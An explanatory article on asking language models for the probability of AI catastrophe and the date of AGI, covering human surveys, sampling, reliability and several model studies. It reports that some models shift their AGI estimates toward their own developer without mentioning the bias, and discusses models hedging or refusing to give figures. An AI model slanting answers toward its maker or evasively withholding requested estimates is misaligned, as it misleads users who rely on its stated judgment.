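# Asking language models for the probability of AI catastrophe and the date of AGI

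## The questions, the human answers and how a model produces a number

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. For years, AI researchers and forecasters have exchanged estimates of P(doom) and of when AGI will arrive. People now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for these estimates and quote their answers.

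The risk question often comes from a survey of humans. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, took a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and asked 241 models for the probability that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

People asking when AGI will arrive either ask for a year or name one and ask for the probability of AGI by then. In principle, one kind of answer can be converted into the other, because both describe the same probability distribution over future years. Someone who gives 2040 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving should also answer 50% when asked for the probability of AGI by 2040.

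### Event, horizon and condition

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasters, would make vague predictions more precise: tie them to an objective measure and set a deadline. Many quoted figures for p(doom) lack one or the other. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes three public estimates together. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the probability of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

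Nobody can rank these three by pessimism. Irving's 50% is consistent with a risk of either 5% or 45% over the next decade. Williams's 70% is a conditional probability, and converting it to an overall probability requires two more numbers. As an illustration, if someone with the same conditional figure saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and a 10% risk if it came, their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

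The choice of event matters just as much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated global risks. Rose Hadshar's post with the institute on the AI results gives median estimates for two AI disasters by 2100: a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Superforecasters gave the catastrophe 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction, and experts gave it 12%, four times their figure for extinction. "Disempowerment" would also include a future in which everybody survives but humans permanently lose control.

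The same experts put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so changing only the horizon raises the answer by a factor of 150. The best recent illustration of how conditions affect the answer comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

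Questions about AGI have the same problem, mostly because definitions of the event differ. The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as a system better than the best human scientists at STEM research. A machine could meet Field's definition without being able to do manual work such as plumbing, which the survey's definition requires.

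In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists inside a company, when it enters ordinary products, and when it affects productivity or employment figures. Defining AGI by ability doesn't settle which of these dates a forecast refers to. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. They also point out that forecasting platforms need criteria someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the predicted dates earlier. On Metaculus, one such platform, the median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026.

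### What humans answer

The table gives the human figures against which people most often hold a model's answer.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Central answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | AI causing extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | AI causing extinction by 2100 | 3% |
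| 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Year with even odds of high-level machine intelligence | 2047 |

The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk went back to the raw data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so a model that answers 50% is far above the median but still well inside that range. Grace and colleagues got replies from only 15% of the people they contacted, and they found that the answers changed with the wording of the questions.

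Other groups give different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a self-selected audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. Among well-known individuals, Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, according to Field.

The tournament figures come from people who had far longer to think and some incentive to be accurate. They argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially moved the other side. So there is no settled human number to check a model's answer against.

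The more recent source for AGI dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose expert panel answered in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

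People usually quote those two years without mentioning that they are conditional. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists (the median was 80% in both groups). They then named a year on the assumption that this happens. The experts' 50% conditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore an overall probability of only 40%. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which they gave a conditional probability of 75%. This calculation is rough, since medians of separate answers need not combine exactly, but it moves the headline date back by years.

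### How a model writes a number

A language model generates a p(doom) the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of writing.

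The picking usually involves chance, and the name for it is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose that after the words "My estimate in percent is" a model gives the token "5" a probability of 30%, "10" a probability of 50% and "20" a probability of 20%. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, they become 23.7%, 65.8% and 10.5%, which makes "10" more likely. At temperature 2, they become more even, at 32.2%, 41.5% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always "10". The model's training is the same in all these cases, but a user who asks once could see 5, 10 or 20.

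The two percentages in this example are easy to confuse. The 10% is the stated probability, which the reader takes as a risk of extinction, while the 50% is a token probability, which is how likely the model is to write "10" at that point in the text. If a number spans several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs.

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever document it is given. Given the extinction question, it might continue with a forum argument or the next item of a questionnaire. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on example conversations and then reward the answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks prefer. This makes some styles of answer, such as a single figure, a range with caveats or a refusal, far more likely than others. It can also change the figure without giving the model new information about AI.

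Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and the final number then depends on what that text contains. For a question *q*, a number *n* and possible reasoning texts *r*,

*P*(*n* | *q*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *q*) × *P*(*n* | *q*, *r*).

In half of its runs, a model might use an expert survey in its reasoning and arrive at 5%, while in the other half it works through scenarios and arrives at 20%. By the time it answers in any one run, it would give almost all its probability to one of those numbers, so only repeated runs would show both.

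Elicitation is the whole procedure for getting an answer from a model, including the wording, the response format, the settings and the way of reading the answer. Kauk sent each model the question as a single message, with no standing instructions from an operator and no web access, at the provider's default sampling settings. Kauk repeated this five times at every level of reasoning the model offers. Someone who types the question into a chat window gets one answer, usually without knowing the settings behind it.

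### Four ways for a number to be good

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Kauk measured it with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models and their reasoning settings rather than between repeat runs. It was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. The second value follows from the first, because the mean of *k* runs has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the single-run value. Here that is 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) ≈ 0.85. Nearly half of the variation among single answers was run-to-run noise, partly because the models gave similar answers, which made the noise a larger share of the total. High reliability would not establish accuracy, since a model could write 10% every time and still be badly wrong.

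Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. In its *FAQ* on the researcher survey, AI Impacts gives the example that anyone who puts extinction within 100 years at 5% must put extinction at any time at 5% or more. The same rules connect p(doom) to the date of AGI. If a model gives an 80% probability to AGI before 2100, and a 10% probability to extinction before 2100 if AGI arrives by then, it must put extinction before 2100 at 8% or more, whatever probability it gives to extinction without AGI. Anyone can check coherence today, without waiting for outcomes, but coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

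Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them happen. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

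A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be less accurate than one who is slightly miscalibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who gives 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one, is slightly miscalibrated because it always rains after the 90% and never after the 10%, but scores 0.01 and is far more useful.

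Forecasts of extinction can't be checked over many days in this way, and Harford writes that to "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance by 2100, another gives it 10%, and humanity survives the century. The first gave survival a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the outcome favours the first by only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to use it.

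Forecasters have looked for ways around this. The tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, which can be scored immediately, although Hadshar warns that there is little evidence linking this skill to long-range accuracy. Tetlock is also involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of increasing severity, starting at a billion pounds in damage or a thousand deaths, because the smaller disasters are observable and might carry information about the larger ones. Both approaches depend on skill at one kind of question carrying over to another. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it does so reliably. Metaculus has been well calibrated on questions that have resolved, but they think this does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

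Forecasts of AGI dates are somewhat easier to check, because people could be around to see whether they came true. But a single event can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and the judges would first have to agree on which definition of AGI to apply.

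## What models say when asked directly

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the researchers' extinction question in a single day, for about $35. No study of AGI dates seems to be that large. The main one is from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Later studies either use a narrower question or cover only a few models.

### The question and the answer format

The models came from OpenRouter, a commercial platform that gives access to many developers' systems. Kauk kept the general-purpose models in its catalogue, leaving out those for coding, role play, image generation and other special tasks. The final 241 came from 33 developers, of which 17 are based in the US, 13 in China and three elsewhere. The oldest model dates from May 2023, but half had been on the platform for no more than eight months. Each model counts once, regardless of how many people use it.

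Kauk opened the prompt with the survey's question, word for word, and then asked for a best estimate between 0 and 1, the bounds of a 90% interval around it, the most likely primary cause if the outcome occurred, and an explanation of at most 150 words. The model had to reply only in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Of 3,330 calls, 96.7% produced a usable answer.

The template has a field for a number but none for declining to give one. The number comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced it, and any reasoning that did must have come earlier.

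Kauk also added the list of possible causes to the survey's question, so every prompt included short descriptions of bioterrorism, automated warfare and deceptive AI. These may have raised the estimates or had no effect. Kauk analysed only one version of the prompt, so we can't tell which from the data.

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, from not at all to a maximum. The headline figures use the mean of five runs at each model's default reasoning level.

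### The estimates

The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23.0 among the researchers.

The median model gave 10%, twice the median researcher's 5%. But the models' mean was well below the researchers' mean of 16.2%, because hardly any models gave the very high answers that raise the researchers' mean.

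Kauk then fitted a regression to find out which features of a model go with a higher estimate. If *μ* is the expected estimate, the regression has the form

log(*μ* / (1 − *μ*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature such as price, release date or reasoning level. Other terms account for similarities among models from the same developer and among answers from the same model. The odds are *μ* / (1 − *μ*). Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds. For example, a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.29 raises the odds to 0.143, a probability of 12.5%.

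| Comparison | Odds ratio for the estimate (95% interval) | An estimate of 10% would become | Odds ratio for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ten times higher | 1.29 (1.16–1.43) | 12.5% | 1.49 |
| Chinese developer instead of US | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 12.2% | 1.38 |
| Released one year later | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 10.5% | 1.21 |
| No reasoning instead of medium | 1.05 (1.00–1.11) | 10.4% | 0.93 |
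| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07 (0.99–1.15) | 10.6% | 1.14 |

The clearest pattern is that more expensive models give higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. The odds increase by about 29% with each tenfold increase in price, so they roughly double over that range. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability, since better models usually cost more. But prices also depend on running costs and on what customers will pay, and the study has no direct measure of capability that could separate its effect from those of the other factors.

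The difference between Chinese and US developers is less certain. When Kauk tested all three regions together, the differences in the estimate were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.069).

Newer models gave about the same best estimates as older ones, but with less spread. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models listed before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those listed from that day on. The newer models' intervals were wider, however, with higher upper bounds.

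More reasoning had a similar effect. It barely changed the average estimate but raised the upper bound, which was 1.5 points lower without reasoning than at the medium level and 2.7 points higher at the maximum level. The lower bound moved much less and was half a point higher without reasoning than at the medium level. Kauk got much the same result when measuring reasoning in tokens instead of levels. A tenfold increase in reasoning tokens left the estimate almost unchanged (odds ratio 0.99) and raised the upper bound slightly (1.04).

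These are averages over many models, so they could hide that some models' estimates rose with more reasoning while others fell. The meaning of the interval is also unclear, since it is a range of probabilities for a single event. If it covers where the estimate might end up after more thought, more reasoning should narrow it, but in these data more reasoning widened it.

Models may not answer 10% to every version of the question. Opper, an AI vendor, hosts an informal "AI Roundtable" on its website, where several models vote on a question and give their reasons. In *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, three of the five models put the probability that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 26–50%, and two put it at 1–10%. Five votes are weak evidence, but the wording is one possible reason for the higher answers. The question is phrased as if superintelligent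 AI will exist, and a model that assumes it will should give a higher probability than one that allows for the chance that it never does.

### The cause the models expect

When models were asked for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe, 88% of answers at default settings were loss of control, which the prompt called "rogue AI". Another 10% were competitive pressure between companies or countries, 1% were failures inside organisations, and almost none were malicious use by humans. Of the 241 models, 221 named loss of control in most of their runs.

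The 88% is the share of answers that named loss of control as the most likely main cause, not the probability that it would be the cause. If every model gave loss of control a 40% chance of being the main cause and each of the other three causes 20%, every answer would name loss of control, even though the other causes had a combined probability of 60%.

Four chatbots gave what looks like the opposite answer two months earlier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to explain how AI might cause human extinction and rank the scenarios by likelihood. All four rated human misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons, as a more pressing threat than AI attacking humans. They ranked robots deliberately exterminating humanity as the least likely scenario.

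Much of this conflict comes from how the two exercises divided the possibilities. 凤凰网's account separates the hostile machine of science fiction from the gradual loss of control over advanced systems. Gemini dismissed the first and ranked the second as the most likely AI catastrophe. Kauk's category covers flawed objectives, drifting goals, power-seeking and deception, so it is broad enough to include both.

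The time frame may also matter, because a threat can be more pressing if it could come sooner. The chatbots discussed loss of control mainly as a longer-term risk, but Kauk's question has no deadline. It also counts permanent disempowerment, which is easier to imagine resulting from AI systems taking control than from an engineered pandemic.

### How far one answer moves between runs

The reliability figures from Kauk's study, 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five, are shares of variance, so a user needs to combine them with the spread of 4.6 points to estimate how much an answer might change on a second try.

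Let *B* be the variance between the long-run averages of different models, and *W* the variance between repeated runs of the same model. The single-run reliability is then

*B* / (*B* + *W*) = 0.54,

which makes *W* about 0.85 times *B*. The mean of five runs still contains a fifth of the run-to-run variance. Since these means have a standard deviation of 4.6 points,

*B* + *W*/5 = 4.6² ≈ 21.2.

Solving the two equations gives *B* ≈ 18.1 and *W* ≈ 15.4. The square root of *W* is 3.9, so one model's answer typically varies by about 4 percentage points from run to run.

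This is only an approximation, because Kauk calculated the reliability over 648 combinations of model and reasoning level, while the 4.6 points are for 241 models at their default reasoning levels. The reliability's 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.62, which would put the movement between about 3.4 and 4.5 points. Models may also differ a lot, and the answers of one that almost always writes 10% would hardly move.

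A standard deviation of four points is large when most models' estimates lie between 3.5% and 15.8%. If a model averages 10% and its answers follow a bell curve, nearly a third of them fall below 6% or above 14%. Someone who asks two models once each and gets 8% and 12% learns very little about which one usually gives the higher number. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 points.

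The averaging also affects the comparison with humans. Each researcher gave one answer, while each model's value is a mean of five, which removes much of the noise. The standard deviation of single model answers would be the square root of *B* + *W*, or about 5.8 points. The researchers' answers vary about four times as much as that, compared with five times in the published figures, so the models still look much more uniform than the researchers.

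### AGI by 2030, asked in 2024

The earlier study of AGI forecasts, *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), found far more disagreement. In July 2024, it asked 16 leading models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%. The paper reports a median of 12.5%, but the individual answers in its tables give a median of 12.25%. The abstract also attributes the highest answer to GPT-4o, while the tables attribute it to a Perplexity model, pplx-70b-online, and list GPT-4o at 45%.

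The answers fell into two groups. Thirteen models gave 15% or less, three gave 38% or more, and none fell in between.

The prompt was much more elaborate than a plain question. It cast the model as a "superforecaster" with a strong record and told it to build a mathematical or statistical model of its choice. It defined AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but then listed three conditions and counted AGI as achieved if any one of them came true:

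- An AI system wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, with no human editing.
- An AI system discovers a new cancer treatment while working with researchers who don't know it is an AI.
- An AI agent runs a multinational corporation alone for a full financial year and achieves record profits.

These conditions don't match the definition. A system that could write one prize-winning article might be unable to do most other intellectual work, yet it would count as AGI here. Since meeting any one condition is enough, the probability of "AGI" must be at least as high as the probability of the most likely condition.

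The prompt also supplied a "base rate" of 1% for AGI by late 2030. Most of the models' answers described their method as Bayesian updating, which multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the event. Nine models explicitly started from the 1%, and their final answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, which implies likelihood ratios from about 3 to about 90. The models had no agreed data for calculating this ratio, so the formula mostly put a number each model had chosen into mathematical form.

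Davide and colleagues describe the models' median as closely aligned with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a 10% probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Treating this alignment as support for the models' forecasts has several problems.

The years and the events both differ. Researchers who give 10% by 2027 must give at least 10% by 2030, and a straight line from their 10% in 2027 to their 50% in 2047 passes through about 16% in 2030. The survey's definition requires beating human workers at every task, which is much harder than winning a journalism prize. The survey also assumed that science continues without major disruption. Davide and colleagues acknowledge that comparing performance directly is inappropriate because the prompts differ.

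The match also holds only for the median. Just three of the 16 models answered within three points of 10%. Davide and colleagues scored each forecast from 1 to 5 by its closeness to the expert figure, and 13 models scored above 4. But the scale sets its lowest score at 47.6%, which is so far from the expert figure that a model answering 3%, less than a third of the experts' number, still got 4.38.

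The expert figure also changes between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047, was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. A model whose forecast matched one survey would have been 13 years off the other. Even perfect agreement with experts would show only that the model reproduces expert opinion on this question, which nobody can yet check against the outcome.

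The study's other prominent number, a reliability of 0.79, comes from a separate exercise in which each of the 16 models graded all 16 AGI forecasts, including its own, on nine criteria. These included the quality of the rationale, the discussion of the base rate and the choice of statistical model. The 0.79 measures how consistently the panel ranked the forecasts once Davide and colleagues averaged the grades of all 16 models, not how reliable the forecasts themselves are.

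A single model's grades had a reliability of 0.2. The higher figure comes from the formula for averaging repeated measurements, 16 × 0.199 / (1 + 15 × 0.199) ≈ 0.80. The calculation also does not account for how generous each grader was. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an average grade of 2.7 out of 5, while DBRX, a model from Databricks, gave 4.8. When Davide and colleagues required the models to agree on the grades themselves, the reliability of the panel average fell to 0.41.

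The grades had little relation to how close a forecast was to the experts' figure. The Perplexity model's forecast of 47.6% had the best average grade but was the furthest from that figure. The study reports one probability per model, with no measure of how much it would vary if the question were repeated. The temperature was 1, so some of the gap between 3% and 47.6% could be random variation between runs.

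### Newer answers about AGI

No later study appears to have asked a large number of models for the year of AGI. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues), the most systematic work from 2026, asks for a probability instead, to test whether a model's answers favour the company that made it. In one test, a user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argues that they won't lead to AGI. The user then asks how likely it is that large language models, from any company, will achieve AGI by 2035.

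In some versions the post also tags an AI company, such as Anthropic or Google. The tag is irrelevant to the question, so it shouldn't change the answer. Betley and colleagues tested six models with three wordings of the question and seven versions of the post, one without a tag and six that each tagged a different company. They collected 1,000 answers for each combination, or 126,000 in total, and dropped any that didn't give a single number.

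The table shows how many percentage points the average answer changed when the post tagged the model's own developer instead of another company.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
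| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.5 | +0.4 | −9.7 |

Averaged over the three wordings, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google. The two GPT models showed no consistent shift. The models rarely mentioned a possible bias in their written reasoning, so a user reading one answer would usually see no sign of it.

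Betley and colleagues interpret the Claude results as a preference for Anthropic, but acknowledge that inferring a model's values from its answers is uncertain. Gemini's answers shifted against its own developer, so not every model favors the company that made it. Whatever the cause, a detail that should be irrelevant moved the average by a few points, and measuring this precisely took thousands of answers. If single answers to this question vary as much as those to the extinction question, a user who asked once with the tag and once without it couldn't tell the shift from noise.

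The probability in this test covers only AGI that comes from large language models. Someone who gave AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and thought language models would be responsible in 60% of those cases, should answer 30%. The answer therefore isn't a general AGI forecast, and it can't be converted into a date. The question also includes a sceptical opinion, even in the version without a tag.

Models' answers about the date of AGI come mostly from Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models* and similar polls on the same site. These polls are weak evidence because only a few models take part, each casting one vote from a short list of options, but they show how differently the same model can answer. In the four-model debate, every model chose 2029–2032, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, those two were among the four that predicted AGI after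 2030, while Kimi K2.5 predicted 2028.

The two results are compatible if the models' estimates were 2031 or 2032, but another debate makes that harder to believe. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, Claude Opus 4.6 first voted for 2030, then switched to 2029 after reading the arguments of Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another Opper debate with the same title, where the options were ranges of years from the present, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of four models that chose 5–10 years, which from 2026 means 2031 to 2036. The other two chose 10–20 years.

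All six models in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 6 models* chose "within 50 years" over a 10-year option. This unanimous result is the least informative one, because AGI within 10 years would also be AGI within 50. The longer option can never be less likely, so a model that predicts AGI in 2029 could choose it without contradiction. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also argued that 10 years was too short, which contradicts their votes for 2029–2032.

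## Refusals, hedges and missing numbers

Kauk's template required a number, and Opper's polls required a vote. Someone who types the same question into a chat window may get neither. The model may refuse, or it may hedge by giving a wide range, a vague phrase or somebody else's estimate instead of committing to one number.

### Five answers without a number

The table gives invented examples of each kind of response.

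| Response | Asked for p(doom) | Asked for the year of AGI | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I can't put a number on that." | "I won't predict a year." | Nothing about the estimate |
| Claim to have no opinions | "As an AI, I have no personal views on this." | "I don't hold opinions about AGI timelines." | Nothing yet, but asking for an estimate instead of an opinion may produce a number |
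| Experts' estimates | "The median AI researcher said 5% in 2023." | "Researchers' median date was 2047." | A figure the reader can check, but not the model's own |
| Wide range | "Somewhere from 1% to 50%." | "Between 2030 and 2060." | Outer limits, with no central estimate |
| Verbal phrase | "It's unlikely." | "Probably within a few decades." | A rough part of the scale |

A wide range is hard to turn into a single number. The midpoint of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but their geometric mean, a common choice for numbers that differ by a large factor, is √(1 × 50) ≈ 7.1%. A range of years is also ambiguous. "Between 2030 and 2060" could be the period in which the model puts most of its probability, or the spread of dates that different experts have named. A model could report that spread accurately and still answer 2035 when asked for a single year.

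It is easy to mistake a model's report of experts' estimates for its own answer. The median model in Kauk's study gave 10%, so if a model quotes researchers' estimate of 5%, recording that as its own p(doom) could halve the true figure. Models also mention experts when they do give a number, and in 18% of valid answers the explanation contained a word such as "experts", "survey" or "forecasters". That count includes remarks like "experts disagree", so it doesn't show how many models took their number from a survey.

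### Where the caution comes from

Post-training shapes how much a model hedges, and developers adjust this between versions. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A user who got a hedge before the update and a number after it might conclude that the model had become surer about AI risk, when only its style had changed.

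Some of the rules behind this training are public. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus. They also worry that a model talking to so many people could nudge all of them towards its own views. But they call deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty, and they want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason. The honesty properties that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* also include being calibrated.

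On a plain reading, Anthropic's rules favour giving an estimate when a user asks for p(doom) and saying how uncertain it is, because the user has requested it and it is a forecast, not a political preference. The rules also let a business that builds a product on Claude tell it to decline certain questions, so the same model might answer on one website and refuse on another.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the defaults include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from across the range of opinion. These rules do not forbid discussing AI risk. OpenAI wrote that people should be able to explore and debate any topic, however controversial, without arbitrary restrictions.

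OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that tone can adapt to context, but only an explicit instruction can override the objectivity default. This may be why "What's your p(doom)?" can produce a survey of opinions while "Give your single best estimate as a percentage" produces a number. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and can have unintended effects.

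Training could lead a model to claim that it has no opinion about a forecast. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI's tests for political bias count it as a fault when ChatGPT acts as if it had personal political opinions. A model trained to avoid this might also avoid giving its own p(doom), especially since AI regulation is a political issue.

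These rules keep changing. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a 29 October 2026 revision of the Spec that adjusted some defaults and dropped most of the detailed style guidance. Kauk queried the models eight days later, so the OpenAI models in that study were almost certainly trained under earlier versions.

Benchmarks push models in the opposite direction, towards answering. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer cost *c* points, a guess would earn

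*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, guessing would pay only above 50%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes a proposal by OpenAI to penalise wrong answers in this way. Nobody can mark an answer about extinction, however, so benchmarks can affect p(doom) only through habits that models pick up on other questions.

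Some hedges may reflect real uncertainty, but readers can't tell which ones from the wording alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that hedges on every response gives no useful signal. One check is to ask the same model other questions. If it gives 1% to 50% for extinction from AI but a single figure for the chance of a recession next year, the wide range may reflect real uncertainty. It could still come from a rule to hedge on controversial subjects, so the comparison should include questions that are very uncertain but uncontroversial, such as the chance of a huge volcanic eruption this century.

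### Is declining the accurate answer?

"What's your p(doom)?" specifies no event, deadline or condition, so an answer of just "10%" depends heavily on a definition the reader isn't given. A model may also do better to quote experts if its own number would mostly restate published surveys, because a citation lets the user check the original, and a percentage alone can look like an independent judgment.

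When a question is vague, a model can reasonably ask what the user means, or state an assumption and then answer. Vagueness is a poor reason to give no number, and it no longer applies once the user has named an event and a date. Uncertainty about the outcome isn't a good reason either, because expressing uncertainty is what probabilities are for. Someone with no idea how a fair coin will land can still say that heads has a 50% chance.

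A better reason to decline is that the number might be unstable or uninformative. It varies by about four percentage points between runs, but that doesn't make it useless, since 10% is still distinguishable from 60%. Most models can write a number when a template requires one, but this doesn't show that the number is informative, because a model can fill in a template even when it has no relevant information.

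If a question doesn't define "catastrophe" or "AGI", asking for a definition is more accurate than giving any single figure. Once the question is specific, a rough estimate with a warning about its quality tells the user more than a refusal. If the estimate is worthless, the user can discover this by repeating or rewording the question, but they can't test an answer without a number this way.

### What a fixed format hides

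A model writing free text can begin with an estimate or a disclaimer. In Kauk's template, once the model has written the field name "probability", a digit is by far the most natural thing to write next. Software did not force the models to follow the template, so they could still refuse.

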